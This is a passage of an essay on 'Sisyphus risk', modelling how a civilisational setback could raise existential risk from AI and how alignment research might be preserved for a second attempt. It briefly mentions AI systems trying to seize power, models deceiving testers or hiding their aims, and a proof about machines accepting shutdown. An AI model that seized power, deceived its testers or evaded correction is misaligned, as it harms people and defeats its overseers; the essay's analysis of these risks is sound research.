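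The worked example of a preservation project put the chance that advanced AI returns at 80 per cent. That is lower than MacAskill's figure for regaining today's technology, and the difference allows for these extra steps and for the warming that now worries Rodriguez.

### A second dangerous period

Even if civilisation recovers, the disaster may have raised existential risk. MacAskill describes how this could happen after the AI transition. Suppose people build superintelligence and survive, and then a war or a pandemic sets technology back by a century or more. Their descendants would have to develop advanced AI and solve the alignment problem again. MacAskill calls the added danger Sisyphus risk, after the king in Greek myth who had to keep pushing the same boulder up a hill. He published the argument at Forethought as a draft for discussion, and said that he used AI wherever he could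 and went from the basic idea to the text in about a day.

His simplest model has two quantities. Let *p* be the chance of existential catastrophe on the first attempt, and let *q* be the chance of a later setback, given that humanity survives that attempt. Assume that there is at most one setback, that civilisation always recovers, and that the second attempt is as dangerous as the first. Humanity can fail at once, with probability *p*. Or it can survive (1 − *p*), suffer a setback (*q*) and fail the second time (*p*). The total risk is

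*p* + (1 − *p*)*qp*.

MacAskill sets *p* at about 17 per cent, Toby Ord's estimate of total existential risk this century. If *q* is 10 per cent, the second term is 0.83 × 0.10 × 0.17, or 1.4 percentage points, and the total rises to 18.4 per cent.

The effect on a single cause can be much larger. Ord puts the existential risk from nuclear war at about 0.1 per cent. MacAskill supposes a 5 per cent chance that a nuclear war after the transition causes a setback, followed by a 10 per cent risk in the second attempt. This adds 0.5 percentage points to Ord's estimate, making nuclear war about six times as important as before. For engineered pandemics, a 10 per cent chance of a setback would add one percentage point to Ord's 3.3 per cent.

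MacAskill's 5 per cent for nuclear war is an assumption, and it looks high. Grilo's simulation implied a yearly chance of about 0.055 per cent for a nuclear disaster that left the world short of food. At that rate, the cumulative chance would take more than ninety years to reach 5 per cent, and some of those famines would not set technology back by a century. The 5 per cent figure is easier to defend if AI sets off an arms race that greatly enlarges the world's arsenals.

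Setbacks could also happen more than once. Let *E* be the chance of eventual existential catastrophe, counting from the start of an attempt. After a setback civilisation is back at the start and faces *E* again, so

*E* = *p* + (1 − *p*)*qE*.

Collecting the terms in *E* gives

*E* = *p* / (1 − (1 − *p*)*q*).

If *p* is 17 per cent and *q* is 10 per cent, *E* is 18.5 per cent, hardly more than with a single setback. If *q* is 50 per cent, *E* rises to 29 per cent.

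Under the formula, a small cut in *p* reduces *E* by an amount proportional to 1 − *q*, and an equal cut in *q* reduces it by an amount proportional to *p*(1 − *p*). When *p* is 17 per cent and *q* is 10 per cent, a one-point cut in *p* reduces *E* about 6.4 times as much as a one-point cut in *q*, because *p* applies to every attempt, while *q* raises *E* only by causing extra attempts. When *p* is 10 per cent, cutting *q* reduces *E* more only if *q* is above 91 per cent.

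This doesn't settle where money should go, because cutting *q* by a point may be much cheaper than cutting *p* by a point. It may also be more natural to compare proportional cuts, such as a tenth off either risk. At MacAskill's values, cutting *p* by a tenth still helps about 11 times as much as cutting *q* by a tenth, but cutting *q* helps more once *q* exceeds about 55 per cent.

MacAskill's draft defined the first attempt as lasting until humanity had both aligned superintelligence and reasonably good global government, but a civilisation that well protected would seldom suffer a setback. When a reader pointed this out, MacAskill agreed that the attempt should end once people have solved alignment. With that definition, Ord's 10 per cent for AI is a better value for *p* than his 17 per cent for all existential risks combined, and a *q* of 10 per cent then adds 0.9 percentage points instead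 of 1.4.

### Following civilisation through more stages

*An improved simple model of recurrent catastrophes* (Arepo, 2023) offers a more detailed model, in which civilisation can be preindustrial, industrial, in a "time of perils" when it has the technology to wreck itself, spread over several isolated settlements, established around several stars, or extinct. It treats the present time of perils, which began with nuclear weapons in 1945, separately from any later one. A later civilisation would have almost no fossil fuels and would have to survive crises like the Cuban missile crisis just to get back to today's technology, but it would have at least one earlier catastrophe to learn from.

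Users of an online calculator based on this model enter the chance of moving from each state to the others, and it calculates the chance of ever settling other stars, which stands in for lasting safety. Arepo published one early set of results, with a warning not to take them too seriously, in which the chance of success is 52 per cent from today's position, 28 per cent from a later time of perils and 23 per cent from a preindustrial state. By these figures, falling back to preindustrial technology would reduce the chance of success by 29 percentage points, which is 56 per cent of the reduction extinction would cause.

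In MacAskill's simplest model, the same fall would not worsen civilisation's prospects if it happened today, because civilisation would recover and its next attempt would be no more dangerous than the one it had missed. The disagreement comes from the inputs, since Arepo assumes that later civilisations have worse prospects and MacAskill's simplest case assumes they don't. A second, fuller calculator has about 65 inputs and allows each new civilisation to start with fewer resources than the last, but neither calculator represents the risk from AI explicitly.

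### Setbacks before and after the transition

MacAskill's extra term applies only to setbacks after the transition, when people have already survived building AI once and a second attempt adds danger. A collapse before the transition delays the first attempt.

Let *c* again be the chance of a collapse before the transition, and let *p*₂ be the risk in the later attempt. If civilisation always recovers, the total risk is (1 − *c*)*p* + *cp*₂, which can be rewritten as

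*p* + *c*(*p*₂ − *p*).

The possibility of a collapse therefore changes total risk by *c*(*p*₂ − *p*). Suppose *p* is 10 per cent and *c* is 1.2 per cent, the chance of a collapse within four years at the higher of the two rates discussed earlier. Total risk then rises by 0.12 percentage points if the later attempt carries a 20 per cent risk, and falls by 0.06 percentage points if it carries a 5 per cent risk.

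The possibility that civilisation never recovers makes a collapse more likely to raise total risk. If *u* is the chance of this, and it counts as an existential catastrophe, the change in total risk becomes *c*(*u* + (1 − *u*)*p*₂ − *p*). If *p* is 10 per cent and *u* is 5 per cent, the collapse leaves total risk unchanged only when the later attempt carries a risk of about 5.3 per cent. At that value of *p*, if *u* is 10 per cent or more, a collapse can't lower total risk however safe the later attempt is.

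A project to preserve alignment research does good if it lowers *p*₂, whether or not *p*₂ would otherwise have been higher than *p*. It could be useful whether a setback comes before or after the transition to superintelligence, and with short timelines a later setback may be more likely. If *p* and *q* are both 10 per cent, there is a 9 per cent chance that humanity survives the transition and then suffers a setback, compared with a 1.2 per cent chance of a collapse beforehand. An archive from after the transition could also contain methods that people had seen work. But later setbacks are a reason to preserve research only if superintelligence leaves civilisation vulnerable to them.

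### Whether aligned AI would end the other risks

An aligned superintelligence might make a later setback very unlikely by preventing wars and stopping pandemics, but MacAskill thinks this is too much to expect so soon. Several rival states or companies might control advanced AI, and it could make biological weapons cheaper and crises faster before anyone had built adequate defences. AI could also cause the setback directly. In one of his scenarios, some AI systems try to seize power and fail, but the fight destroys the power grid. In a slower one, frightened governments ban advanced AI while birth rates keep falling, until after several centuries too few people remain to keep complex industries going.

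Readers of MacAskill's draft raised the good objection that a society with robots and advanced AI could lose most of its people in a pandemic and still restart its industry quickly. Robots don't catch diseases or depend on harvests, and a small number of AI systems could hold the practical knowledge of nearly every trade. The objection is weaker for war, because a war could also destroy the data centres and chip factories. Settlements in space would eventually protect against both, but MacAskill expects them to take a long time even with advanced AI.

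The remaining Sisyphus risk therefore depends largely on how many years pass between solving alignment and having good protection against everything else. At the higher of the two collapse rates, 0.3 per cent a year, *q* reaches 10 per cent after about 35 years. If good protection arrives within five years, *q* is only 1.5 per cent, and the second attempt adds about 0.13 points to existential risk instead of 0.9. The yearly rate could be much higher in the turmoil after the transition, but a short gap would still remove most of the danger.

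A single, widely trusted coalition could shorten the gap by controlling the leading AI systems, since fewer powers could then start a world war. MacAskill considers this a modest argument for concentrated control, and he accepts that an incompetent or malevolent coalition would be terrifying. Trying to gain such control could also provoke a nuclear attack from states that expected to lose.

### What surviving once would show

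MacAskill's formula treats the AI transition as a new gamble for each civilisation. But much of the uncertainty may be about whether alignment is manageable or hopeless for any civilisation. One reader of the draft compared a fair coin with a coin that has either two heads or two tails, where nobody knows which. Both offer an even chance of heads on the first toss, but after one head, only the fair coin can still land on tails. If alignment is like the second coin, a civilisation that has managed it once would manage it again, and a setback would add no further risk from AI.

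Most people's beliefs lie somewhere between the two coins. A beta distribution is a standard way to describe uncertainty about a probability. Beta(*a*, *b*) has a mean of *a* / (*a* + *b*), and *b* goes up by one each time the event fails to happen. Suppose somebody's belief about the risk is Beta(0.1, 0.9). The mean is 10 per cent, but most of the weight is close to zero and some is close to one. After one successful transition, the belief becomes Beta(0.1, 1.9), which has a mean of 5 per cent. This halves the estimated risk of a second attempt, and Sisyphus risk with it. Someone more confident that the risk was near 10 per cent would learn less. Beta(1, 9) has the same initial mean, but one successful transition lowers it only to 9.1 per cent.

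MacAskill accepted the point and replied that it also counts against alignment work today. If the outcome is already nearly certain, research can't change it, so only the cases where effort still makes a difference are worth planning for. He added that engineered pandemics seem more like a matter of chance, so the objection applies less to them.

A first success at aligning AI would show that alignment was possible for particular companies using particular methods, but a later civilisation might have different methods and less time. Another reader was more hopeful because some current alignment techniques closely resemble those that make AI capable, such as reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. People who rediscovered how to build advanced AI might therefore also rediscover much of how to align it.

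A collapse before the transition provides no such reassurance, because nobody has succeeded yet. If the difficulty of alignment is fixed and nothing else differs between the attempts, *p*₂ equals *p*. The collapse then raises existential risk only because civilisation might never recover.

### Whether the survivors would be wiser

The people who make the later attempt might also approach AI differently. A society that had grown up among ruins might be more cautious and build stronger institutions. If its historians learned that their predecessors had reached advanced AI, or nearly reached it, governments would have decades of warning that the present world did not have. But investors would also learn from that history that neural networks repay enormous spending, and they might start an AI race earlier and run it faster.

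MacAskill doubts that memories of disaster help much, and notes that the 1918 influenza did not seem to prepare the world for Covid-19. One of his readers disagreed, suggesting that earlier pandemics had improved the response, including the rapid development of vaccines. Even if that reader is right, only a century separated the two pandemics, and Rodriguez's estimates allow for recoveries that last thousands of years.

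Survivors might also have worse governments. Open Philanthropy fears that an authoritarian regime could take hold during a long stall in progress and use advanced technology to make its power permanent. MacAskill expects a rerun to go worse because unusually good results tend to be followed by more ordinary ones (regression to the mean). He believes that the present world is unusually democratic and is handling AI unusually well, though he calls that a low bar. If AI carries a 5 per cent risk now and would carry 20 per cent in a rerun, a 10 per cent chance of a setback after the transition adds about two percentage points, or two-fifths of the original risk.

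By the same argument, anyone who thinks the present world is handling AI unusually badly would expect a rebuilt civilisation to handle it better. There is no second civilisation to compare with ours, so predictions based on regression to the mean depend mostly on what a person already thinks of this one.

A setback could also change what kind of society follows. Even if the survivors' descendants got through their AI transition safely, they might build a crueller or kinder society than the present one would have built. MacAskill suspects that this matters at least as much as the change in existential risk, but he is unsure whether a setback would make the resulting society better or worse.

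### The claim that a setback would help

If *p*₂ can be lower than *p*, a collapse before the transition might in principle reduce existential risk. One commenter on A_donor's 2022 post wrote that a nuclear war or severe pandemic that halted economic progress for decades might be one of the few ways left to survive advanced AI, while admitting that the thought was morbid. Like A_donor, the commenter expected a collapse to slow AI development more than alignment theory, and added that a smaller world would have fewer competing projects. Another commenter asked why people should not worry that somebody who believed this would try to cause such a disaster and kill a large part of the world's population.

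The alarm was reasonable, because for a person who is pessimistic enough about AI, the formula can give a lower existential risk with a collapse than without one. With *p* at 50 per cent, *u* (the chance of never recovering) at 10 per cent and *p*₂ at 30 per cent, the risk is 37 per cent after a collapse and 50 per cent without one. But nobody can measure *p*₂, and the advantage disappears if it is 45 per cent instead of 30. It also disappears if *p*₂ stays at 30 per cent but *u* is 30 per cent instead of 10.

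Whatever its effect on later existential risk, a catastrophe that killed 90 per cent of humanity would kill more than seven billion people, and most of the survivors would lose nearly everyone they knew. A guess about that effect can't justify causing such a catastrophe or hoping for one. Anyone who tried to cause a setback also couldn't control its size, and might cause the extinction they were trying to prevent.

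A collapse would be a poor way to gain time for alignment research. It would kill many researchers and leave others looking for food. An agreed slowdown in AI development would give the same researchers extra years with their colleagues, computers and salaries intact.

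## What alignment research would survive, and whether it would still be useful

The third premise of the argument for preparing is that much alignment research would disappear without special effort, and that losing it would make the second attempt more dangerous. Both claims are more plausible for some kinds of research than for others.

### The four parts of the field

Written results are the easiest part to keep, although papers, code and laboratory notes are mostly digital, and MacAskill expects almost all digital archives to decay if the power stays off for years and nobody maintains them. A reader of his draft pointed out that a few gigabytes of papers cost almost nothing to copy, so a text can outlast any one disk if somebody keeps moving it to a working one. Somebody would probably do this in a country like Australia after a war in the Northern Hemisphere. Unpublished results are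 more likely to be lost, because the only copies may be on one company's servers in a country that is a likely target. Later researchers would have to redo any lost work, which might take a mathematician a few months for a proof but would require rebuilding or finding a large model before they could repeat an experiment on it.

Tacit knowledge is harder to save. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes a definition of it as knowledge that "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly". In alignment research, tacit knowledge includes knowing which training tricks work, how to interpret a model's puzzling behaviour, and which ideas failed and why. A team that spends half a year on a method that fails seldom describes it as fully as it would a success, so a later researcher who has only the papers may repeat the work.

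Few people do alignment research. MacAskill expects that a collapse that killed 90 to 99 per cent of humanity would kill most of them and leave the rest struggling to survive. If the field had 1,000 members and they died at the same rate as everyone else, 10 to 100 would be left, perhaps in several countries with no way to contact one another. Their death rate could well be higher, because so many of them live near likely targets. Knowledge of small-scale farming would survive much better, because a great many people have it.

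Computing equipment would be the hardest part to replace. Capacitors dry out, solder joints crack, and some expensive systems stop working when they can't contact a licensing server. Even an undamaged copy of a trained model is useless without suitable chips and many layers of compatible software. MacAskill thinks a later civilisation would have very little chance of switching an old AI system back on without first reinventing much of the computer industry. One of his readers was more optimistic about a setback that came after superintelligence, because survivors would still have some working machines for the first couple of decades. The AI running on them could advise on how to maintain a few chips and move its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to a longer-lasting medium. If the setback came before superintelligence, survivors would have no AI system capable enough to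 guide this work.

### Lost scientists and bombed laboratories

One commenter on A_donor's post thought keeping experts alive might matter as much as archiving their work, because newcomers may be unable to learn the intuitions experts build over years. German history provides a test of how much people matter compared with equipment.

Good universities tend to have both good scientists and good laboratories, so an ordinary comparison between universities can't separate their effects. *Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger, 2016) separates them by using two shocks that did not depend on how well a department was doing. The Nazi government dismissed scientists, most of them because they were Jewish or had Jewish ancestry, and Allied bombing later destroyed university buildings. Departments differed in how much they lost from each shock.

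Losing 10 per cent of its scientists reduced a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations in the short run, about four times the 0.05 reduction from losing 10 per cent of its facilities to bombing. The effect of losing scientists persisted in the long run, while the effect of the bombing did not. Output fell most in departments that lost star scientists.

The quick recovery from bombing is weak evidence that data centres would recover as quickly. German universities could rebuild their laboratories because the country's industry recovered and someone still made the instruments, but after a collapse there might be no one making chips. Research also depends much more on expensive equipment now than it did then. An effect measured per 10 per cent loss can't simply be multiplied by nine for a field that loses 90 per cent of its members.

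The finding about people probably does carry over to alignment, because the field is so small that a handful of researchers may supply most of the promising ideas. The field's youth helps somewhat, since a newcomer has less to learn than a new chemist had in 1933. In normal times the field could also recruit replacements from machine learning, which is much larger, but a collapse would kill or scatter those people too.

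### What weapons designers could not write down

Nuclear weapons are the best-studied case of a dangerous technology that depends on a small group of experts. The sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995) that humanity could partly "uninvent" the bomb. If designers stopped working and trained no successors, anyone who wanted the weapon later would have to reinvent much of it, even if they had the documents.

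Their evidence begins with the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. The version of the study in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* recounts how badly the project's leaders misjudged the task. In 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, the future director of the Los Alamos laboratory, thought about three experienced physicists and as many younger ones could solve the theoretical problems. The idea of the bomb was essentially complete by early 1943, but the laboratory ended up with a technical staff of about 3,000. One bomb design failed because plutonium from reactors behaved differently from the tiny samples made earlier. Another needed explosives shaped more precisely than any industry had required.

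Decades later the designers had computer programs of up to a million lines, but they told MacKenzie and Spinardi that the programs left out major pieces of physics, so it took judgement to know which outputs to trust. A new designer needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained, and in the late 1980s the United States had only about fifty good designers. One of them had tried to put the knowledge into a classified textbook and failed.

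The Soviet programme came closest to a test of working from documents alone. In 1945 a spy, Klaus Fuchs, supplied a detailed diagram and description of the American plutonium bomb, and Soviet physicists set out to copy it. This took them four years, slightly longer than the original project. Their leader, Yuli Khariton, said that they had to repeat all the calculations and experiments. However, much of the delay came from having to build a plutonium industry in a country devastated by war, rather than from a lack of tacit knowledge. The documents did show the team what had worked, so it felt able to pursue fewer approaches in parallel.

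Livermore, a second American weapons laboratory founded in 1952, is a less clear case. Staff with the right clearance could read everything Los Alamos had written, but relations between the laboratories were poor. Livermore's first two bombs fizzled in 1953, and it had no successful test until March 1955, partly because it had chosen to try a new uranium compound instead of copying Los Alamos.

Other facts count against the theory. Most later nuclear powers had little personal contact with earlier programmes, yet as far as anyone knows their first tests all succeeded. MacKenzie accepts this as evidence against a strong version of his own view. *How three students designed an atomic bomb*, in Nautilus, describes the "Nth Country Experiment" at Livermore, in which three young physicists who knew nothing about nuclear weapons successfully designed one from unclassified sources. Some of the designers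 who stressed their own judgement were also fighting a proposed ban on nuclear tests, so they had a motive to exaggerate its importance. MacKenzie and Spinardi allowed in a newspaper summary of their work, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, that people willing to take short cuts might put together a crude device reasonably quickly.

A capable later team with good papers could probably reproduce the basic methods of alignment research, but it would take longer than the papers suggest. Less knowledge should be lost with software than with bombs, because programs can be copied exactly, unlike castings of high explosive. But large-scale training is more like the weapons programs, in that theory explains only part of what happens and the rest depends on people with experience.

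Researchers can pass their skills to a new generation even after their main experiments stop. After Congress halted nuclear tests in 1992, senior weapons experts at Los Alamos often worried that the laboratory was about to lose critical skills. According to the Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works*, the laboratories trained new scientists with simulations and with underground experiments that stopped short of an explosion. But they used some of the world's most powerful supercomputers, which survivors of a collapse would not have.

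### Mathematics on paper

A_donor hoped that after a collapse, theory would advance for decades while a lack of chips halted AI development. A commenter on the 2019 comparison of AI safety with preparing for a loss of industry similarly argued that losing supercomputers would hurt AI development far more than AI safety. Denkenberger replied that a world without industry could support far fewer researchers, who would just be doing mathematics on paper. He thought a long loss of industry would make most AI safety work infeasible, and that losing cities and cooperation beyond the clan would end it altogether.

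Feeding 100 researchers would take little land but many farmers. Denkenberger and colleagues estimate that farming without industry would yield about 1.3 tonnes of dry food per hectare a year. A person needs roughly 0.2 tonnes, so a hectare would feed about six people, and 100 researchers would need less than 20 hectares. But if a farming household can spare a sixth of what it grows, it takes five such households to support one that doesn't farm. A hundred researchers with families would then depend on about 500 farming households, which would also have to support doctors, smiths and guards. A rich valley with a stable government could manage that, but its people would need a reason to use their surplus to support research on a danger that might be centuries away.

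Mathematics on paper can still be valuable. Alan Turing described a universal computing machine in 1936, before anyone had built an electronic computer, and his theory applies to today's machines. Much work on how an ideal agent should reason, or when it would resist correction, also requires only pen and paper.

The harder problem is that theorists would have nothing to check their ideas against. At Los Alamos, some of the world's best physicists treated the implosion of a plutonium sphere too formally until Geoffrey Taylor, who had long experience with fluids, gave them the right intuitions. Experiments then suggested that the sphere collapsed more slowly than the mathematical model predicted. An isolated school of alignment theorists could work for a century on a mistaken assumption that an afternoon of experiments on a real AI model would have exposed.

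The prospects are better where industry partly survives. An Australian university that still had electricity could run its existing computers for years and experiment on small models, but a shortage of new chips would keep anyone from training large ones. A_donor's hope is most realistic in this kind of disaster, provided the government doesn't need every engineer to keep the grid and water supply working.

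### AI systems as alignment researchers

Alignment research is meanwhile becoming more dependent on computers. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI systems do work that human researchers normally do. For each of ten known failures, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), the systems proposed methods and data for training a model further. The training had to improve the model's results on several safety tests at once while largely preserving its general ability.

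The best methods significantly reduced all ten failures. The improvement also appeared on a test the systems had not used, in longer conversations designed to expose bad behaviour, and in models up to 4.7 times as large. Giving the systems human researchers' ideas to start from did not improve their results, so Chen and colleagues suggest that the systems may not need guidance from experienced people for this kind of work.

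Researchers already knew how to measure all ten failures, so the experiment doesn't show that AI systems can find a failure nobody has thought of, or tell whether a model that passes every test is hiding its aims. Those tasks still seem to depend on people, and alignment theorists worry about them most.

If AI systems take over more of the routine work, a collapse would do more damage to the field, because the skill would be in models that need data centres and fewer young researchers would have learned it by doing the work themselves. Anyone with the weights can copy a model's skill exactly, so unlike a weapons designer's judgement, which dies with him, it could in principle survive for as long as the disk that stores it. But the copy would be no help until somebody rebuilt the chips to run it, and a civilisation with such chips would already be close to building advanced AI of its own.

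### Alignment knowledge and AI-building knowledge

Even alignment research that survives might not make the second attempt at building AI safer. One of MacAskill's readers argued that he should have measured how much alignment knowledge survives relative to knowledge of how to build AI. On this view, a civilisation that lost both would be better off than one that lost only the alignment knowledge.

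As an invented example, suppose a later civilisation would need 60 years from its first computers to build advanced AI and 70 years to learn to control it, leaving a dangerous period of ten years with powerful systems it couldn't control. If it finds an archive that brings control forward by 15 years and advanced AI by 5, both arrive in year 55 and the dangerous period disappears. If the same archive instead brings AI forward by 20 years, AI arrives in year 40 and control in year 55, so the dangerous period grows to 15 years.

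Without special effort, knowledge of how to build AI may well survive or be recovered more readily than knowledge of how to control it. Another reader thought that the most important ideas for building AI would fit into a small book, if its users were willing to do a lot of tedious work to apply them. Those ideas are already in ordinary machine learning textbooks, which are probably in far more libraries than anything on alignment. A third reader expected later entrepreneurs and scientists to try very hard to recover old technical knowledge, even from damaged hard drives, because knowing which inventions would pay off would make them rich. They would have a stronger commercial reason to look for better ways to build AI than for ways to control it.

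The reader who had proposed comparing the two kinds of knowledge then had second thoughts, because saving knowledge of how to build AI could make the second attempt safer. Much alignment research requires a working model to study. If later builders knew the methods for making AI but had few chips, they could make weak systems early and study them for years while the supply of chips slowly grew. If they had plenty of chips but not the methods, a single discovery might take them quickly from weak systems to very strong ones. Whether saving the methods would help therefore depends on whether chips or ideas limit progress the second time, and nobody can know that now. After a severe collapse, chips look like the more probable limit, since a good chip factory is far harder to recreate than a textbook.

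### Rediscovery

Preserving alignment techniques adds little if a later civilisation would work them out anyway. One of MacAskill's readers expected a later civilisation to rediscover techniques such as reinforcement learning, which also make AI capable.

The experiment by Chen and colleagues strengthens this argument. Their AI systems came up with effective methods without starting from human ideas, so a later civilisation with similar systems could probably have them do the same. But the systems needed tests that defined the ten failures, and a later civilisation might not recognise those failures until one had done serious harm. A clear list of the ways models have misbehaved, with instructions for detecting each, might therefore be more useful than the remedies. It would also be short, and a reader could follow most of it without having seen a twenty-first-century computer.

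Records of failure are similarly useful. The Soviet team saved effort because it knew which design had worked, and an alignment team would save effort by knowing which promising methods had failed. Rediscovering a failure can take a lot of work, especially if the method works well on weak systems but fails on strong ones.

Rediscovery must also happen in time. A technique that takes five years to find won't help a company that will release a dangerous system in two. An archive could therefore help even if people would eventually have rediscovered everything in it.

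### A proof and a training recipe

Later AI may also be so different from today's that current results don't apply to it. This risk depends on the kind of result, and is probably lower for a simple proof about agents than for a recipe for training a language model.

Suppose a machine is considering an action whose value to people is *U*. The machine doesn't know *U*, which is negative if the action would do harm. It can act at once, for an average value of E[*U*]. It can switch itself off, for a value of 0. Or it can wait for a person who knows *U* and will allow the action only if *U* is positive. The average value of waiting is

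E[max(*U*, 0)].

The value of max(*U*, 0) is never less than *U* or 0, so its average is never less than E[*U*] or 0. A machine whose goal is to maximise the value to people therefore never does better by avoiding human control. If the action has a 60 per cent chance of being worth 10 and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −20, acting at once is worth −2 on average, switching off is worth 0 and waiting is worth 6 on average.

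The proof fits on half a page and applies to any machine that meets its assumptions, including one built a thousand years from now on principles nobody has thought of. But the assumptions are demanding. If the person knew nothing about *U* and decided by tossing a coin, waiting would be worth −1 on average, and the machine would do better to switch itself off. The proof also doesn't show how to build a machine that has *U* as its objective.

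The remedies that Chen and colleagues tested, by contrast, provide usable instructions for reducing deception in a particular kind of language model, and there is evidence that they work. But they assume that the new model has already learned from an enormous quantity of human writing, and that test results mean the same thing for it as for the old one. The remedies might still work with small changes for a civilisation that rebuilt language models within a century, partly from surviving textbooks, but after a recovery that took several thousand years, they could be of only historical interest.

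In the formula for the expected benefit of preservation, *d* was the amount by which having the research lowers existential risk in the second attempt. For a single result, it can be split into three factors:

*d* = *k* × *n* × *g*.

Here *k* is the chance that the result applies to later AI, *n* is the chance that people would not otherwise have found it in time, and *g* is how much it lowers the risk if both are true. For illustration, suppose the recipe has a *k* of 50 per cent, an *n* of 10 per cent and a *g* of two percentage points. Then *d* is 0.1 points. If a deeper theorem about agents has a *k* of 90 per cent, an *n* of 50 per cent and a *g* of only 0.2 points, its *d* is 0.09 points. The theorem would lower the risk far less, but the two results are worth almost the same because the theorem is more likely to apply and less likely to be found in time otherwise.

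The earlier worked example of a preservation project assumed a *d* of two points. At these values, an archive would need about twenty such results, each with a separate benefit, to reach that. Many alignment results address the same few problems, so two points looks optimistic for the research that exists today. A method that people had seen control a superintelligent system would have a much larger *g*, so the case for preservation is stronger if the setback comes after the transition.

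### Research that also helps to build AI

Some alignment research would help later builders develop AI sooner. Training a model on people's judgements of its answers makes it safer, but also more useful and therefore more profitable. An automated alignment researcher is a more extreme case, because a system that can invent and test training methods for safety could probably do the same for capability. An archive that included working copies of such systems might speed up the development of advanced AI more than the development of ways to control it.

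The risk is much smaller for other material. A proof about when machines should accept correction, or a description of how a model deceived its testers, gives an engineer very little help in building AI. These results are also among the most likely to apply to unfamiliar kinds of AI. If the archive is meant to make the second attempt safer, they should have priority over training code, even though the code would be more useful to alignment researchers today.

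## Ways to preserve knowledge and keep researchers working

The fourth premise is that people can preserve alignment research, or the ability to do it, at modest cost. This is easiest to defend for texts, since a large share of the field's public writing fits on a memory card that costs a few dollars. Keeping researchers alive and working is harder, and a settlement that could support them through a long collapse would cost millions.

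### What to put in an archive

When A_donor proposed an archive in March 2022, people connected with EleutherAI, a collective that does open AI research, were already gathering the field's writings. They wanted to train language models to help with alignment research, but A_donor noted that an archive needed the same collection. Kirchner, Smith and colleagues released a dataset that June with their paper *A descriptive, not prescriptive, overview of current AI Alignment Research* (2022). They began with an existing bibliography, added articles by hand and left out doubtful cases. At first, the number of alignment papers on the main preprint server seemed to have fallen in recent years. The team suspected that their collection was incomplete, so they trained a program to recognise alignment research. It found so many missing papers that the corrected count showed a rapid rise.

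Most of the work classed as "alignment foundations" was on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site, and relatively few people had written it. An archive of academic papers alone would therefore miss much of the theory, which is the part most likely to apply to unfamiliar kinds of AI. Some important topics may be absent from any public collection because researchers thought them too dangerous to write about.

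Volunteers at AISafety.info, a website that answers questions about AI risk, later took over the dataset. They describe it as a work in progress in StampyAI's *AI Alignment Research Dataset*. They planned to add new articles automatically, according to *AI Safety Chatbot*, but a reader later commented there that the dataset had not been updated. The files on an older list for StampyAI's *alignment-research-dataset* total about 440 megabytes. Each entry is text with a title, authors, date and web address, so graphs and diagrams are probably missing. Somebody would also have to convert the files from a format meant for programs into one that people can read comfortably.

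*Preparing for AI-assisted alignment research* points out that published work shows little of how researchers proceed step by step. An archive meant to train newcomers should therefore include laboratory notes, recorded discussions and accounts of failed methods. Collecting these would take researchers' time, which costs far more than storage.

### Digital copies

The cheapest measure is to make many copies of the research. A commenter on A_donor's post suggested putting the main alignment websites into Kiwix, an app that stores sites for use without the internet. People around the world could download them and receive an update every month or so. The commenter also proposed burying old phones with copies on them. This would protect the research against the loss of a company, a city or even a continent, as long as working computers remained somewhere.

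However, devices decay. The table uses MacAskill's account for drives, and its figures for paper, CDs and glass come from A_donor, who described the research as shallow. Hackaday's *Why did GitHub ship all our software off to the Arctic* (2020) gives archival film's official rating as 500 years and its expected lifespan as at least 1,000.

| Medium | Likely life without maintenance | What a reader needs |
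|---|---|---|
| Solid-state drive | May start losing data after a few years | A compatible computer and electricity |
| Hard disk | Longer, but moving parts fail over decades | The same, and perhaps specialist repair |
| CD | About 50 years in good conditions | A CD drive, a computer and electricity |
| Acid-free paper | 500 years or more in good conditions | Knowledge of the language |
| Archival film | 500 to 1,000 years | A magnifier for text, or a scanner and computer for coded data |
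| Etched steel | Uncertain; fine lettering may corrode | Knowledge of the language |
| Project Silica glass | 10,000 years or more | Very advanced reading equipment |

None of these materials has a record long enough to confirm the longest lifespans claimed for them. For example, the 1,000-year figure for film is based on simulated ageing tests by Piql, the company that makes it, according to New Atlas' *GitHub buries 21 TB of open source data in an Arctic archive*.

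The critic of MacAskill's draft who was more hopeful about digital storage assumed people would keep copying the files. Without copying, storing the files on more devices makes them last only a little longer. If half of the remaining copies failed every ten years, a thousand copies would shrink to about one after a century, and ten thousand would last only 33 years longer. People could keep the number steady by replacing each copy before it fails.

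The critic is therefore right if some region can still make computers after the collapse, or at least keep old ones running until trade resumes, but MacAskill is right if the old machines wear out, probably within a few decades, before anybody can build new ones. Recovery from that kind of collapse could take centuries. Survivors could print the most important files while their computers still worked, but they would have more urgent uses for paper and electricity, so it would be safer to print the files now.

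### Paper, steel and film

At about 3,000 characters a page, the 440-megabyte dataset would fill roughly 150,000 pages. Printing it once at three cents a page would cost about $4,500. A 3,000-page selection would cost $90, so copies for a hundred libraries would cost $9,000 plus binding and postage. One commenter on A_donor's post had already reformatted a long book of essays on rationality to make it easier to print, and had printed several copies, hoping some would survive.

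Printed copies would be usable after almost any disaster that leaves people who can read. But paper can burn or rot, and survivors may use it as fuel to keep warm. Ordinary paper also contains acid that makes it brittle, so the quality of the paper matters. Storing sets of copies in many countries protects against most of these risks, but libraries may still discard books that nobody has borrowed for decades.

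Stone and metal suit only very short texts. Another commenter found a price of £1.95 a letter for carving gravestones. At that rate, a 10,000-character summary would cost £19,500 and the full dataset more than £800 million. Stainless steel is cheaper, but corrosion that hardly weakens a beam can erase lettering a tenth of a millimetre deep. The longest outdoor study of steel that one commenter could find lasted ten years. More valuable metals resist corrosion better, but people tend to melt them down.

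The largest existing model for a long-term archive is the Arctic Code Vault. GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, copied its active public projects on 2 February 2020 and had them written to 186 reels of film. The reels are in a former coal mine on Svalbard, a Norwegian archipelago in the Arctic that a treaty keeps demilitarised. According to GitHub's *Arctic Code Vault*, the store lies 250 metres deep in permafrost, and climate change should affect only the outermost few metres.

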